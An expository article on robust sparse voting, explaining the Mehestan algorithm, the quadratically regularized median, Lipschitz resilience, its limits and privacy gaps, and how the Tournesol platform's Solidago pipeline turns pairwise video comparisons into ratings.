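# Robust sparse voting: the Mehestan algorithm and its use on Tournesol

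## Scoring many items with few votes each, and limiting what one voter can do

Robust sparse voting is the problem of giving a collective score to every item in a very large collection when each voter judges only a few items, voters use different scales, and some voters may be malicious. Peer review at a scientific conference is a small example, where each reviewer reads a handful of papers out of hundreds or thousands, and each paper's acceptance depends on the few people who happen to read it. A platform that asks users to rate videos has the same problem with millions of items. Nobody can watch more than a tiny part of the catalogue, and a typical video gets very few ratings or none.

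Peer reviewers differ in how they score papers. Some junior reviewers never go beyond "weak accept" or "weak reject", others give strong verdicts freely, and a few recommend rejection almost every time. With three reviews per paper, the decision can depend more on who reviewed the paper than on its content. Random assignment would spread the risk of harsh reviewers evenly across papers, but conferences match papers to reviewers by expertise, so a whole topic can end up with harsh reviewers.

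Dishonest votes are a separate difficulty. If there are far more items than all the honest voters together can cover, some items will have hardly any honest votes, and an attacker can target those items.

*Robust Sparse Voting* set out this problem in February 2022. Youssef Allouah, Rachid Guerraoui, Lê-Nguyên Hoang and Oscar Villemaud wrote it while at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. Their algorithm, Mehestan, is named after an early Persian parliament. It first puts voters on a common scale, then combines their scores so that no single voter can move any item far. The limit on influence is the more basic idea, because the scaling step needs it too. Voters help set one another's scales, and a malicious voter could abuse that.

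A revised version, *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024), appeared in May 2024 at AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics. Much of the revision concerns vocabulary. The 2022 version used "Byzantine", a term from distributed computing, for voters who may do anything, and "W-Byzantine resilience" for protection against them, where W is the amount of voting rights an attacker needs to move a score by one unit. The 2024 version uses "Lipschitz resilience" instead and replaces W with L = 1/W, the distance that one vote can move a score. So W = 10 in the old notation is L = 0.1 in the new, and a smaller L means more protection. The revision also moved a theorem about the scaling problem from the main text to an appendix. The text below uses the 2024 terms.

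### Votes, missing scores and the limit L

There are N voters and A items. Voter n gives a score θₙₐ to each item a in some subset of the items. A missing score is not treated as zero, and a voter who has not rated an item has no direct effect on its final score. Each voter also has a voting right wₙ, which is a weight of zero or more. The voting rule takes the weights and the incomplete lists of scores and returns a score for every item. It must treat a voter with weight zero as absent.

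A rule is L-Lipschitz resilient if adding or removing one voter of weight 1 changes each item's score by at most L, whatever that voter and the others report and however few others there are. A voter of weight w can change a score by at most wL. Changing a vote is equivalent to removing one voter and adding another, so a voter of weight 1 can shift a score by at most 2L by changing their vote.

The designer fixes L in advance, and the guarantee has to hold for that value. Allouah and colleagues see a small L as useful beyond items with few votes, because it also keeps totals steady when the platform updates them as voters revise their scores. This matters if somebody wants to discredit a poll by making a group's opinions look erratic.

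The standard statistical measure of robustness is the breakdown point, the smallest share of the inputs that an attacker must control to push the result arbitrarily far. *Quadratically Regularized Medians in Metric and Wasserstein Spaces* (Bonnet-Weill, Tacchi-Bénard and Zaupa, 2026) gives the mean's breakdown point as 1/n for n inputs. The median's approaches one half, the highest possible for any rule whose result shifts by the same amount as the inputs when they all shift together. The median therefore seems safe if most voters are honest.

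Honest voters have to be the majority on each item, not just across the whole platform. Suppose a platform has 10,000 honest users and ten malicious ones. The attackers are about 0.1 per cent of the electorate, but if all ten rate a video that nobody else has rated, they are 100 per cent of its voters. A platform with millions of videos will always have some that nobody has rated. Recommender systems have a related weakness. Allouah and colleagues cite an attack on graph-based recommenders in which fake profiles amounting to 1 per cent of users led the system to recommend a chosen item a hundred times more often.

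The breakdown point is also a yes-or-no test of whether attackers can push a result to infinity. As Bonnet-Weill and colleagues point out, it does not measure how much damage a minority can do short of that. Lipschitz resilience quantifies this damage and does not require an honest majority.

### Why the mean and the median fail

The mean does not limit one voter's influence. If ten voters each give an item a score of 1 and an eleventh gives it −1000, the mean is (10 − 1000)/11 = −90. The eleventh voter could instead bring the mean to any value y by reporting 11y − 10.

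The median is the value that leaves at most half of the voting rights on either side. If several values qualify, Allouah and colleagues take the one closest to zero. In the example above, the median stays at 1 whether the attacker reports −2 or −1000. But on an item with a single voter, the median is whatever that voter reports.

Adding more voters does not fix this. If 100 voters give an item 0 and another 100 give it 100, the median is 0 by the tie-breaking convention. One more voter who reports 100 moves the median to 100. The same happens with a million voters in each camp, and the gap between the two camps' scores can be arbitrarily large, so no value of L covers every case. Trimmed means, which discard the most extreme scores before averaging, fail in a similar example.

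This is consistent with the median's good reputation. *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (Nakada and Yoshimura, 2026) proves that the median is the only efficient rule satisfying two robustness conditions when each voter has one favourite point and likes others less the farther they lie from it on either side. One condition is that variations in the tails of the distribution of favourites must leave the decision unchanged, which protects against extreme reports. Lipschitz resilience has to limit the effect of a deciding vote between two equal camps, which need not be extreme.

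Restricting scores to a fixed range, say from 0 to 1, limits the change one voter can cause to 1, but under either the mean or the median, an item's only voter can still set its score anywhere in that range. Weighting votes does not help, because both rules depend only on relative weights. An item's only voter has the same power over its score with a voting right of 0.01 as with a voting right of 1.

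### The quadratically regularized median

The authors' answer is the quadratically regularized median, or QrMed. For voters of weight 1 who give an item the scores θ₁, …, θₙ, it is the number z that makes

z²/(2L) + Σ|z − θₙ|

as small as possible. (With unequal voting rights, each term |z − θₙ| gets the factor wₙ.) Without the first term, this is the ordinary median, since a median minimizes the sum of distances to the reported scores. The first term adds a cost for moving away from zero, and the cost climbs faster the farther z goes.

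The item's score behaves like a bead on a rod, tied to zero by a spring. Each voter pulls the bead towards their own score with one unit of force, however far away that score is. The spring pulls back with force z/L when the bead is at z, and the bead comes to rest where the forces balance. An extra voter adds one unit of force, which moves the bead by at most L because the spring's force changes by one unit over that distance.

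For the proof, let J(z) be the quantity to minimize before the new voter arrives, and let m be the point where it is smallest. At m the slope of J is zero, or zero lies between the slopes on its two sides if J has a kink there. As z moves away from m, the spring's slope changes by 1/L per unit of distance, and the voters' terms can only add to this change because their slopes never decrease as z grows. So at distance d from m, the slope of J has size at least d/L. This property is called strong convexity. It also guarantees exactly one minimum, so QrMed needs no tie-breaking convention.

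A new voter of weight w adds the term w|z − θ|, whose slope is at most w in size. At the new minimum m′, this slope and the slope of J cancel, so the slope of J there is also at most w in size. Since it is at least |m′ − m|/L in size, |m′ − m| ≤ wL. This bound does not depend on the new voter's score or the number of other voters, so it holds even on an item with no honest votes.

With L = 0.1, the spring pulls with force 10z. A single voter who says 5 pulls with one unit of force, which stretches the spring only to 0.1. Ten voters who say 1 have just enough force to bring the score to 1. If one attacker then pulls the other way, the net force drops to nine units and the score falls to 0.9. With five attackers, it falls to 0.5. The table compares these results with the mean and the median.

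| Votes on one item | Mean | Median | QrMed, L = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One voter says 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Ten say 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten say 1, one says −1000 | −90 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Ten say 1, five say −1000 | −332.7 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Twenty say 1, five say −1000 | −199.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 say 0, 100 say 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 say 0, 101 say 100 | 50.2 | 100 | 0.1 |

The median does better than QrMed in the third and fourth rows. When an item has a solid majority of honest voters who agree, attackers cannot move the median, but each of them can move the QrMed score by 0.1. This loss disappears in the fifth row because twenty honest voters exert ten more units of force than they need to hold the score at 1, and attackers must overcome that surplus before the score moves.

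Two other properties of QrMed matter for Mehestan. If each voter's score changes by at most a given amount, QrMed changes by no more than that amount, so small errors in the scores cause only small errors in the result. And as honest votes accumulate around a common value, QrMed converges to that value, because the voters' combined force grows while the spring's strength stays the same.

### What the protection costs

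The most obvious drawback is that items with few votes stay close to zero. An item with k votes always scores between −kL and kL. At L = 0.1, a video that three people rate at 5 gets 0.3, while one that thirty people rate at 1 gets 1. This caution may be sensible for a recommender, but it disadvantages good items that few people have found.

QrMed's result therefore depends on where zero is on the scale. If ten voters all give an item a score of 1, QrMed returns 1. If they all raise their scores by ten, to 11, it still returns 1, while an ordinary median would rise to 11. The designer must therefore decide what score an unknown item deserves and put zero there.

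Bonnet-Weill and colleagues interpret this choice statistically. QrMed is the most probable true score if we start with a bell-shaped prior centred on the default value and assume that voters' errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails than the bell curve. In the formula above, L is the variance of the prior. A small L corresponds to strong confidence that an item's true score is near the default value until many people report otherwise.

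The other drawback is that the bound applies to each voter separately, so F malicious voters of weight 1 can together move a score by up to F times L. In the ten-voter example, ten attackers cancel the honest votes and twenty bring the score to −1. A thousand accounts could move an item by 100. Lowering L does not solve this, because it weakens honest and malicious votes alike. At L = 0.01, an attacker needs ten times as many accounts, but an honest community also needs ten times as many votes to raise a good video to the same score.

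The guarantee is therefore only as strong as the limit on how many accounts one person can hold, which has to come from outside the voting rule. Allouah and colleagues mention reports that Facebook removed 15 billion fake accounts in two years.

### Measuring disagreement, and votes that are distributions

The same construction works for quantities other than a central score. *Solidago* (2022), the paper on the software that computes scores for the video-rating platform Tournesol, uses it to define a resilient measure of disagreement. This measure is a regularized quantile of the distances between each voter's score and QrMed, with a separate regularization term that pulls it toward a default value. One voter can move the measure by at most 2L, since their vote can shift both QrMed and the quantile.

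The measure describes how far voters are from QrMed, which is somewhat different from how far they are from one another. If twenty people all give an item a score of 5, QrMed at L = 0.1 is 2, so the measured deviation is not zero even though the voters agree completely.

In November 2026 Bonnet-Weill and colleagues extended QrMed from single numbers to metric spaces, which cover any kind of object between which one can measure distance. They focus mainly on inputs that are probability distributions, as when each source reports a range of possibilities with its uncertainty. They compare distributions with the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least work needed to move probability around until one distribution matches the other. One corrupted input can shift the usual average under this distance arbitrarily far, as it can with the ordinary mean, and the entropy terms that people often add to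 ease the computation do not prevent this.

Adding a quadratic pull towards a default distribution fixes this, but how fully depends on the distance used. One version of their regularized median is fully Lipschitz resilient. For another, they prove a weaker property called Hölder resilience, which bounds the attackers' influence by a power of their combined weight. When that power is below one, a small group can have more than its proportional share of influence, but its influence is still limited.

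Bonnet-Weill and colleagues also remark that such rules cannot be exact, meaning that even when all inputs agree on a value, the rule will not in general return it. The original QrMed can return the agreed value if enough people vote, because it weights voters differently. Bonnet-Weill and colleagues mostly let the weights add up to 1, so the result stays within a region of fixed size around the default, however many people vote. In the original rule, each voter adds a full unit of weight, so the reachable region grows with turnout. At L = 0.1, ten voters who agree on a score between −1 and 1 get exactly that score, but a score of 5 requires fifty voters.

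### Privacy, and a gap in the proof

Limiting what one voter can change also helps protect privacy. If a person's vote hardly alters the published result, a little random noise can hide whether the person voted at all, which makes it harder to coerce voters. Differential privacy formalizes this idea. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, an update of a 2006 conference paper, define a procedure as ε-differentially private if adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. They show that adding Laplace noise of scale S/ε is enough to guarantee this, where the sensitivity S is the most that one person can change the output.

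When every voter has weight 1, Allouah and colleagues add independent Laplace noise of scale L/ε to each score that Mehestan returns. They state that the complete list of scores is then ε-differentially private. Their one-sentence proof uses the Laplace mechanism and the resilience guarantee.

The following objection comes from my own check of that proof, not from a published criticism. The argument is sound for a single published score, because one voter changes it by at most L and noise of scale L/ε is enough to mask a change of that size. For a list of scores, however, the sensitivity in the Laplace theorem is the *sum* of the changes over all entries. Lipschitz resilience limits each change separately, so the sum over A items can be as large as A times L. The privacy factors for the individual scores, e^ε each, multiply, so the general argument gives only a factor of e^(Aε) for the whole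 list.

An example with one voter shows that the gap is real. If nobody votes, every score is zero. Suppose one person then rates 51 items, one of them lowest and the other fifty clearly higher. Mehestan's last step is a QrMed that uses L/7 instead of L to leave room for voters' influence in the earlier steps, so each of the fifty scores rises by L/7. With noise of scale L/ε, this vote makes some outcomes more probable by a factor of e^(50ε/7). At ε = 1 that factor is more than a thousand, while the theorem's limit is about 2.7.

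Adding noise of scale AL/ε to every item's score would restore the guarantee but make the scores much less accurate. With 300 items, L = 0.1 and ε = 1, the noise has scale 30, while the scores may be around 1. If QrMed were the whole algorithm, a platform could use less noise by capping the number of items each person rates, since a voter would then affect only those items. But in Mehestan, a voter's scores also help set other people's scales, so they can change the scores of items the voter never rated.

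## How Mehestan puts voters on a common scale

QrMed limits how much one voter can change an item's score, but it uses every reported score as is, even though one reviewer's 3 may mean the same as another's 8. Mehestan therefore converts all scores to a common scale before applying QrMed.

Allouah and colleagues treat two lists of scores as expressing the same preferences if they cover the same items and you can turn one into the other by multiplying every score by a positive number and adding a constant. Only the relative sizes of the gaps between scores matter, so a voter who gives three films 1, 2 and 4 has the same preferences as one who gives them 10, 30 and 70.

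### Sparse unanimity

Sparse unanimity is a basic test of whether a voting rule gets the right answer when everybody agrees. It requires the rule to recover the voters' shared preferences, up to scale, under three conditions. First, each voter's scores match the true scores of the items they rated, apart from that voter's own multiplier and constant (unanimity). Second, for every two voters, there is a pair of items that both scored, and each voter gave the two items different scores (comparability). Third, every item has at least N₀ voters (participation). N₀ may depend on the true scores but not on who rated what, so the rule must work even if some voters rate mostly good items and others mostly bad ones, provided that every two voters remain comparable.

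Even when all voters agree and are honest, comparability is a strong assumption because it must hold for *every* pair of voters. On a platform with millions of videos, two users will often have no video in common.

Allouah and colleagues remarked in the 2022 version that a resilient rule that recovers unanimous preferences must also come close when preferences are nearly unanimous. If F dissenters join voters who meet the three conditions, the dissenters can move each score by at most F times L from the correct result.

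### Why normalizing each voter separately fails

Normalizing each voter's scores corrects for different scales if everybody rates everything, but it can fail badly when votes are sparse, even if all voters are honest and agree. Min-max normalization, for example, rescales each voter's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

Suppose that items 1 to 300 have true scores equal to their numbers. Each voter rates items 1 and 2 and one other item, and each of the other items has many voters. A voter who rates items 1, 2 and 3 gets the normalized scores 0, 1/2 and 1, while a voter who rates items 1, 2 and 300 gets 0, 1/299 and 1. Every item from 3 to 300 therefore receives a 1 from all its voters, so no rule that combines the votes item by item can tell these items apart. Taking medians gives scores that have a correlation of only about 0.14 with the true scores (the present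 author's calculation), and the correlation falls towards zero as the number of items grows.

Other normalizations do no better. Standardization, which gives each voter's scores a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, assigns about 1.15 to both item 10 and item 300. Allouah and colleagues use this example to prove that no rule can be sparsely unanimous if it normalizes each voter's scores without reference to other voters and then scores each item using only the votes on that item. The theorem makes some technical assumptions, such as that the rule treats all voters equally and all items equally, and that its result does not jump when scores change slightly. The mean, the median and QrMed all satisfy these assumptions.

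Other voters' scores provide the missing information. Everyone in the example rated items 1 and 2, and the true gap between them is the same for everyone. After normalization, this gap is 1/2 for the voter who rated item 3 and 1/299 for the voter who rated item 300. Multiplying the second voter's scores by 149.5 therefore puts them on the same scale as the first voter's.

Using other people's scores in this way creates a new vulnerability. If a voter prefers item *a* to item *b*, an attacker who disagrees can try to shrink that voter's scale until the preference almost disappears, even without rating either item. Aligning everyone on a few reference items is also unsafe, because attackers with very little voting weight could change which items serve as references and abruptly change everyone's scale.

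### A mean with limited influence

Mehestan must average the voters' opinions about one another's scales without letting any of them dominate. QrMed is not exact enough because its pull towards zero would leave a small error that differs from voter to voter, so the scales would not quite match. An ordinary mean would match them exactly, but a single extreme value could shift it by any amount.

The Lipschitz-robustified mean, LrMean, combines QrMed with the ordinary mean. Given n numbers, it first computes their QrMed with L/4 in place of L. It then moves any number more than nL/4 from that centre to the nearest end of the interval with that radius, and takes the ordinary mean of the results. At L = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 for ten voters and 2.5 for a hundred. The interval is narrow when there are few voters, which limits the effect of extreme values, and it widens as more voters join until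 it contains all the honest voters' values.

One extra voter can move the result by at most L, through three effects. The radius grows by L/4, which moves the mean by at most L/4. The centre moves by at most L/4, which also moves the mean by at most L/4. Finally, the newcomer's number enters the average. After clipping, it is at most two radii from the mean of the others and has weight 1/n, so it moves the mean by at most L/2.

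LrMean equals the ordinary mean once there are enough voters. If all the numbers lie between −D and D, then so does the centre, and no number is more than 2D away from it. The interval therefore contains them all when nL/4 is at least 2D, that is, when n is at least 8D/L. The designer does not need to know D in advance. Allouah and colleagues describe LrMean as the hardest part of the design.

### The four steps

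**Min-max normalization.** For each voter n, Mehestan replaces the score θₙₐ of item a with

xₙ(a) = (θₙₐ − lowest score of n) / (highest score of n − lowest score of n).

If a voter gave all their items the same score, all the normalized scores are 0.

**Scaling.** For each comparable voter m, Mehestan takes every pair of items a and b that both n and m scored and that each of them scored differently. It computes the average ratio of the gaps,

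sₙₘ = average of |xₘ(a) − xₘ(b)| / |xₙ(a) − xₙ(b)|.

This number is in effect m's vote on how far to stretch n's scores. It can be very large. If n gave two items normalized scores of 0.500 and 0.501, an attacker who gives them 0 and 1 produces a ratio of 1,000 for that pair. Mehestan therefore combines the votes with LrMean:

sₙ = 1 + LrMean(sₙₘ − 1), over all m comparable with n.

Subtracting 1 and adding it back makes 1 the default, so a voter with no comparable voters keeps their normalized scale.

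**Translation.** Two voters can now have gaps of the same size but different starting points. For each voter m who shares at least one item with n, Mehestan computes the average difference between their scaled scores on the shared items,

τₙₘ = average of sₘxₘ(a) − sₙxₙ(a),

and then sets τₙ = LrMean(τₙₘ).

Voter n's score for item a on the common scale is sₙxₙ(a) + τₙ. Each item's final score is the QrMed of these scores over all voters who rated it.

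The scaling step works because each voter's own factor cancels. If all voters agree, and normalization has multiplied the true gaps by some factor kₙ for each voter n, then voter m's vote on n's scale is exactly kₘ/kₙ. The mean of these votes is K/kₙ, where K is the average of all the factors. Multiplying voter n's gaps by K/kₙ replaces the factor kₙ with K, which is the same for everyone. This requires every voter's average to include the same set of voters, which comparability ensures.

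### Why each part runs at L/7

Mehestan uses L/7 instead of L in every LrMean and QrMed, because one malicious voter can affect an item through all the steps. If such a voter joins with weight 1, every other voter's scaling factor changes by at most L/7. Since normalized scores lie between 0 and 1, the scaled scores also change by at most L/7.

In the translation step, each τₙₘ is a difference between scaled scores, so it can move by 2L/7. Allouah and colleagues allow for LrMean doubling this change to 4L/7, because both the numbers and the centre of the interval move. The newcomer's own entry adds L/7, for a total of 5L/7. With the L/7 change from the scaling step, the other voters' scores on the common scale can move by up to 6L/7, and QrMed's output moves by no more than that in response. The newcomer's direct vote on the item adds the last L/7.

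The doubling is more cautious than necessary, by the present author's calculation. Clipping a number to an interval means taking the median of the number and the interval's two ends. If none of these three values moves by more than some amount, neither does their median. LrMean therefore does not amplify changes, and L/5 would give the same guarantee as L/7 while letting each honest vote count for 40 per cent more.

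### A worked example

Allouah and colleagues illustrate sparse unanimity with four items and two equal groups of voters. The first group rates items 1 to 3 and the second rates items 2 to 4. The groups have the same preferences, but the second uses a scale twice as wide.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| First group reports | −3 | −2 | 0 | – |
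| Second group reports | – | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| First group, normalized | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | – |
| Second group, normalized | – | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| First group, common scale | −1/6 | 1/6 | 5/6 | – |
| Second group, common scale | – | 1/6 | 5/6 | 7/6 |

Min-max normalization followed by a median would give the items scores of 0, 0, 2/3 and 1, so items 1 and 2 would tie. Mehestan compares the groups on items 2 and 3. The normalized gap between these items is 2/3 in both groups, so every scaling factor is 1. The second group's scores for these items are 1/3 lower than the first group's. A voter in the first group therefore gets translation votes of 0 from their own group and −1/3 from the other, with a mean of −1/6. For a voter in the second group, the mean is +1/6.

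After translation, the groups agree on the scores of both shared items. The four scores are −1/6, 1/6, 5/6 and 7/6. Their gaps of 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3 are in the same proportion as the true gaps of 1, 2 and 1.

### How many voters the guarantee requires

The paper's main result, Theorem 3, proves that Mehestan is L-Lipschitz resilient and sparsely unanimous. It also guarantees that the highest and lowest final scores differ by at least 1 when the unanimity conditions hold. Without this requirement, a designer could achieve any L by multiplying all scores by a small enough number.

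The participation threshold is

N₀ = (8/L) × (largest gap between true scores / smallest nonzero gap)².

In the worked example the largest gap is 4 and the smallest is 1, so at L = 0.1 the threshold is 80 × 16 = 1,280 voters per item. Only one group rates item 1 and only one rates item 4, so each group needs 1,280 members. (The paper asks for half as many per group, apparently an oversight.)

By this report's own calculation, far fewer voters are enough in practice, at 82 per group. The translation step needs 47 per group before LrMean stops clipping. The last step needs all 82 because a QrMed at L/7 lets each vote raise a score by at most 1/70, and item 4 has to reach 7/6.

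The constant 8 needs checking because the printed proof applies LrMean with L, while the algorithm uses L/7. Correcting only this would turn 8 into 56, and 1,280 into 8,960. By the present author's calculation, 8 is still correct, because the proof overestimates how widely the numbers spread. Let r be the ratio of the largest to the smallest gap. In both the scaling and translation steps, the inputs to LrMean span at most r − 1, which never exceeds r²/4. They include zero, since each voter is also compared with themselves, so the centre of the clipping interval lies within their span. With 8r²/L voters, the interval's radius at L/7 is 2r²/7, which is larger than r²/4, so LrMean clips nothing. The final scores are at most r in absolute value, which is within the 8r²/7 that QrMed can reach.

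Even with the smaller constant, the threshold becomes very large when two items are nearly tied. Adding a fifth item with a true score of 1.01 to the example reduces the smallest gap to 0.01 and raises the threshold to 12.8 million voters per item. The proof has to allow for voters who rated only the two nearly tied items, because min-max normalization stretches the gap between those items to the full range from 0 to 1.

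The threshold is also proportional to 1/L, so stronger protection requires more participation. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether every algorithm faces this trade-off or only theirs.

### Simulations

Allouah and colleagues tested Mehestan on artificial data with 150 voters and 300 items. They drew the true scores from a bell curve and gave each honest voter a random multiplier and constant. Each voter rated each item with a fixed probability, called the density, which ranged from about 0.025 to 0.2. To bias the sparsity, they deleted the ratings that one half of the voters gave the best fifth of items and the ratings that the other half gave the worst fifth. They repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds and measured the correlation between the result and the true scores.

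"Robust Sparse Voting" compares four methods: the median of the raw scores, the median after min-max normalization, Mehestan with L = 0.1, and Mehestan with L = ∞, which amounts to using ordinary means and medians throughout. The raw median did poorly everywhere. Without malicious voters, both versions of Mehestan recovered the true preferences once the density was high enough, but the median after min-max normalization did not. Mehestan did only slightly worse with L = 0.1 than with L = ∞.

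At the lowest densities, however, min-max plus median beat Mehestan. Allouah and colleagues attribute this to a lack of comparable voters. I estimate that fewer than 1% of voter pairs are comparable at a density of 0.025, against about 60% at 0.1. So a new platform with few ratings per user might do better with the simpler method at first.

Mehestan's advantage was larger when the true scores were extreme. When they came from a Cauchy distribution, which produces occasional huge outliers, min-max plus median did very poorly because one outlier squeezes all of a voter's other scores together. Mehestan was less affected. It also did better when each voter could rate only items from the top 60 per cent or only those from the bottom 60 per cent. In a separate test, reported in the 2022 version, Allouah and colleagues hid 40 per cent of the ratings, including some voters' scores for the best and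 worst items, and Mehestan's result still correlated perfectly with its earlier one.

The attack experiment fixed the density at 0.1 and raised the share of malicious voters to about 14 per cent. Attackers rated every item, while honest voters rated only about 8 per cent of them, so attackers cast most of the votes on an average item once they made up more than roughly 7 per cent of voters. Mehestan withstood the attack better with L = 0.1 than with L = ∞, where attackers could distort the scales.

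The attackers in the experiment all submitted the same randomly drawn scores. They did not concentrate on items with few honest votes or try to shrink particular voters' scales, which are the attacks that motivated the design. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that limiting voters' influence helps against crude interference, but only weak evidence of how well it works against a competent attacker. The honest voters were also idealized, since they agreed perfectly and made no errors.

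The simulations also do not test Theorem 3. Among 300 scores drawn from a bell curve, some pair will be almost equal, so I estimate that the theorem's threshold is typically more than a trillion voters per item. The simulated items had at most about 30 votes each, and many pairs of voters were not comparable. Mehestan's good results at higher densities are therefore encouraging, but the theorem does not explain them.

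The simulation results are also hard to reconcile with the algorithm as printed. At a density of 0.1, most items get about 15 votes, and those in the top and bottom fifths get half as many. With L = 0.1, the last step caps scores at 1/70 per vote, or about 0.21 for most items and 0.11 for the best ones, while votes on the common scale run roughly from 0 to 1. Most items should therefore hit the cap, and the best should end up below average ones. It seems implausible that this would give a result only slightly worse than with L = ∞. One possible explanation is that the simulation code used a weaker pull towards zero than L/7 implies, in which case the results overstate how well Mehestan works at the stated level of protection. This, too, is this report's calculation and not a published criticism.

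### Running time and open questions

Putting voters on a common scale is the slowest part of Mehestan. With A items and N voters, in the worst case it compares every pair of items for every pair of voters, which takes O(A²N²) time. Doubling both the items and the voters then makes it take sixteen times as long. Sparse votes reduce the work because the algorithm compares only items that both voters rated. Allouah and colleagues also suggest recomputing the scales only occasionally, assuming they change slowly. Tournesol uses an adapted version of the algorithm, as *Solidago* describes.

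Sparse unanimity guarantees little when voters are deeply divided. A stronger property, sparse majority, would require the rule to recover any preferences shared by a majority of sufficiently active voters. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no Lipschitz-resilient rule can have this property. The difficulty is that when two almost equal camps have exactly opposite preferences, one person changing sides can reverse the majority, and the rule would then have to reverse its ranking of all the items. It could avoid a large jump in the scores only by keeping them nearly equal whenever the vote was close.

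"Robust Sparse Voting" leaves open whether Mehestan is strategyproof, meaning that no voter can gain by misreporting their preferences. QrMed alone gives voters little reason to exaggerate, since a voter's pull on the result is equally strong however far their score is from it. In Mehestan, the same scores also affect how much other people's scores are stretched and shifted, so a voter might gain by misreporting their opinion of one item to change the result for another.

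## How Tournesol turns comparisons into video ratings

Mehestan takes numerical scores as input, but Tournesol users compare videos instead of scoring them. Tournesol is an open-source platform, run by a Swiss association, on which volunteers judge YouTube videos. A user picks two videos and moves a slider towards the one they think more people should see. The software then estimates how much each user values each video, sets how much each opinion counts, and combines the results into one public rating per video.

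Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Tournesol* that they built the platform because recommendation algorithms learn from data that anyone can tamper with. In their view, safe algorithms first need a large and secure collection of human judgments. Users choose whether to publish their judgments, and anyone can download the public ones. According to VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations*, the platform used this dataset early on to recommend videos in English, French and German.

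Users compare two videos with a slider, which in 2021 was described as running from 0 (the left video is far better) to 100 (the right video is far better). The default question is which video "should be largely recommended", and users can also compare videos on nine optional criteria, such as reliability and clarity. Hoang and colleagues preferred comparisons to direct ratings because people use rating scales differently.

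Tournesol's first algorithm combined the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to derive scores from pairwise contests, with a framework called Licchavi. It followed the principle "one contributor, one unit force", and QrMed limits each voter in the same way. Since September 2023 the platform has used Solidago, which handles each criterion separately and works in six steps: trust, voting rights, individual scores, scaling, aggregation and a final conversion to readable numbers. The *Pipeline* page of Solidago's documentation lists the default settings used below.

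### Trust and voting rights

Solidago counts a comparison only if there is some evidence that a real person made it and that this person has no other accounts. The main evidence is an email address from a trusted domain. Tournesol's team keeps the list of trusted domains by hand and includes a domain if it seems hard to create many fake accounts there. In 2021 the list contained the domains of EPFL and the World Health Organization, but not Gmail. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement excludes most potential contributors and does not rule out fake accounts.

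Vouching lets other people in. A user can declare that another account belongs to a real person who uses no other account, and some of the voucher's trust then passes to that account. An account with a trusted email address starts with a trust of 0.8 in the documentation (1 in the paper), and other accounts start with 0. If all vouches have equal strength, the trust of user n is

min(1, starting trust of n + 0.8 × Σ trust of m / (5 + kₘ)),

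where the sum covers everyone who vouches for n, and kₘ is the number of people for whom m vouches. A user with a trust of 0.8 who vouches for one person gives that person about 0.11. If the user vouches for ten people, each gets about 0.04.

This formula limits how much trust a dishonest voucher can add. Nobody's trust exceeds 1, so one voucher passes on less than 0.8 in total. The recipients can pass on less than 0.8 of what they received, and so on, so the total stays below 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 4, however many accounts the voucher invents. Fake accounts that vouch only for one another get no trust. In the worst case, a corrupt but fully trusted user could add almost 4 to their own trust of 1, and so bring almost as much trust to a video as five honest people.

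Solidago then turns trust into a voting right for each user on each video. If it used trust alone, newcomers without a trusted address would have no vote. It therefore tops up the rights of users with little trust, but limits the total top-up on a video to 2 plus 0.1 times the combined trust of the users who rated it. If their combined trust is 10, the total top-up is at most 3, which could give three untrusted accounts a full vote each or 300 accounts 0.01 of a vote each.

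At L = 0.1, each unit of voting right moves the result by at most 0.1 in the aggregation step. Untrusted accounts share 3 units on this video, so any number of fake ones can directly move its score by at most 0.3. QrMed alone does not limit the combined effect of many accounts. However, genuine newcomers share the same 3 units, so an attacker who floods a video with fake accounts can leave them with almost no influence.

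On a video that no trusted user has rated, untrusted accounts still get 2 units of voting rights. As a separate safeguard for such cases, Tournesol recommends a video only if at least three contributors have rated it, as *Solidago* explains in an appendix. A user who keeps a rating private gets half the usual voting rights for it.

### From comparisons to one user's scores

Solidago next estimates each user's scores from that user's comparisons alone, using a generalized Bradley–Terry model. The original model covers contests that end in a win or a loss, where the probability of winning depends on the gap between the two scores. The generalized version also covers answers of different strengths, such as slider positions.

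Let r be the slider position, converted to a scale from −1 to 1, with positive values favouring video a over video b. In the model, a user whose true scores for the videos are θₐ and θ_b gives the answer r with a probability density proportional to exp(r(θₐ − θ_b)). If the scores are equal, every slider position is equally likely. The larger the gap between them, the more likely the answer is to be near the higher-scoring video's end of the slider.

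Solidago chooses the scores that make

Σ θₐ² / (2 × 7²) + Σ [Φ(θₐ − θ_b) − r(θₐ − θ_b)], with Φ(d) = log(sinh d / d),

as small as possible. The first sum covers the videos and pulls every score gently towards zero. The second covers the comparisons and favours scores that make the user's answers likely. As with QrMed, the quadratic term guarantees exactly one solution.

For a user who has made just one comparison, the formula gives these gaps between the two videos:

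| Slider position | r | Gap between the scores |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 75 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 90 | 0.8 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 9.9 |

A user who puts the slider at 75 therefore gives the preferred video about 0.85 and the other about −0.85. The gap grows quickly near the end of the slider, and without the pull towards zero it would be infinite at 100.

The model is also monotonic, which means that moving the slider towards a video never lowers that video's score. The scores of all the videos that a user has compared depend on one another, so a method without this property could lower a video's score when the user favours it more strongly. Users would then have a reason to misreport their preferences.

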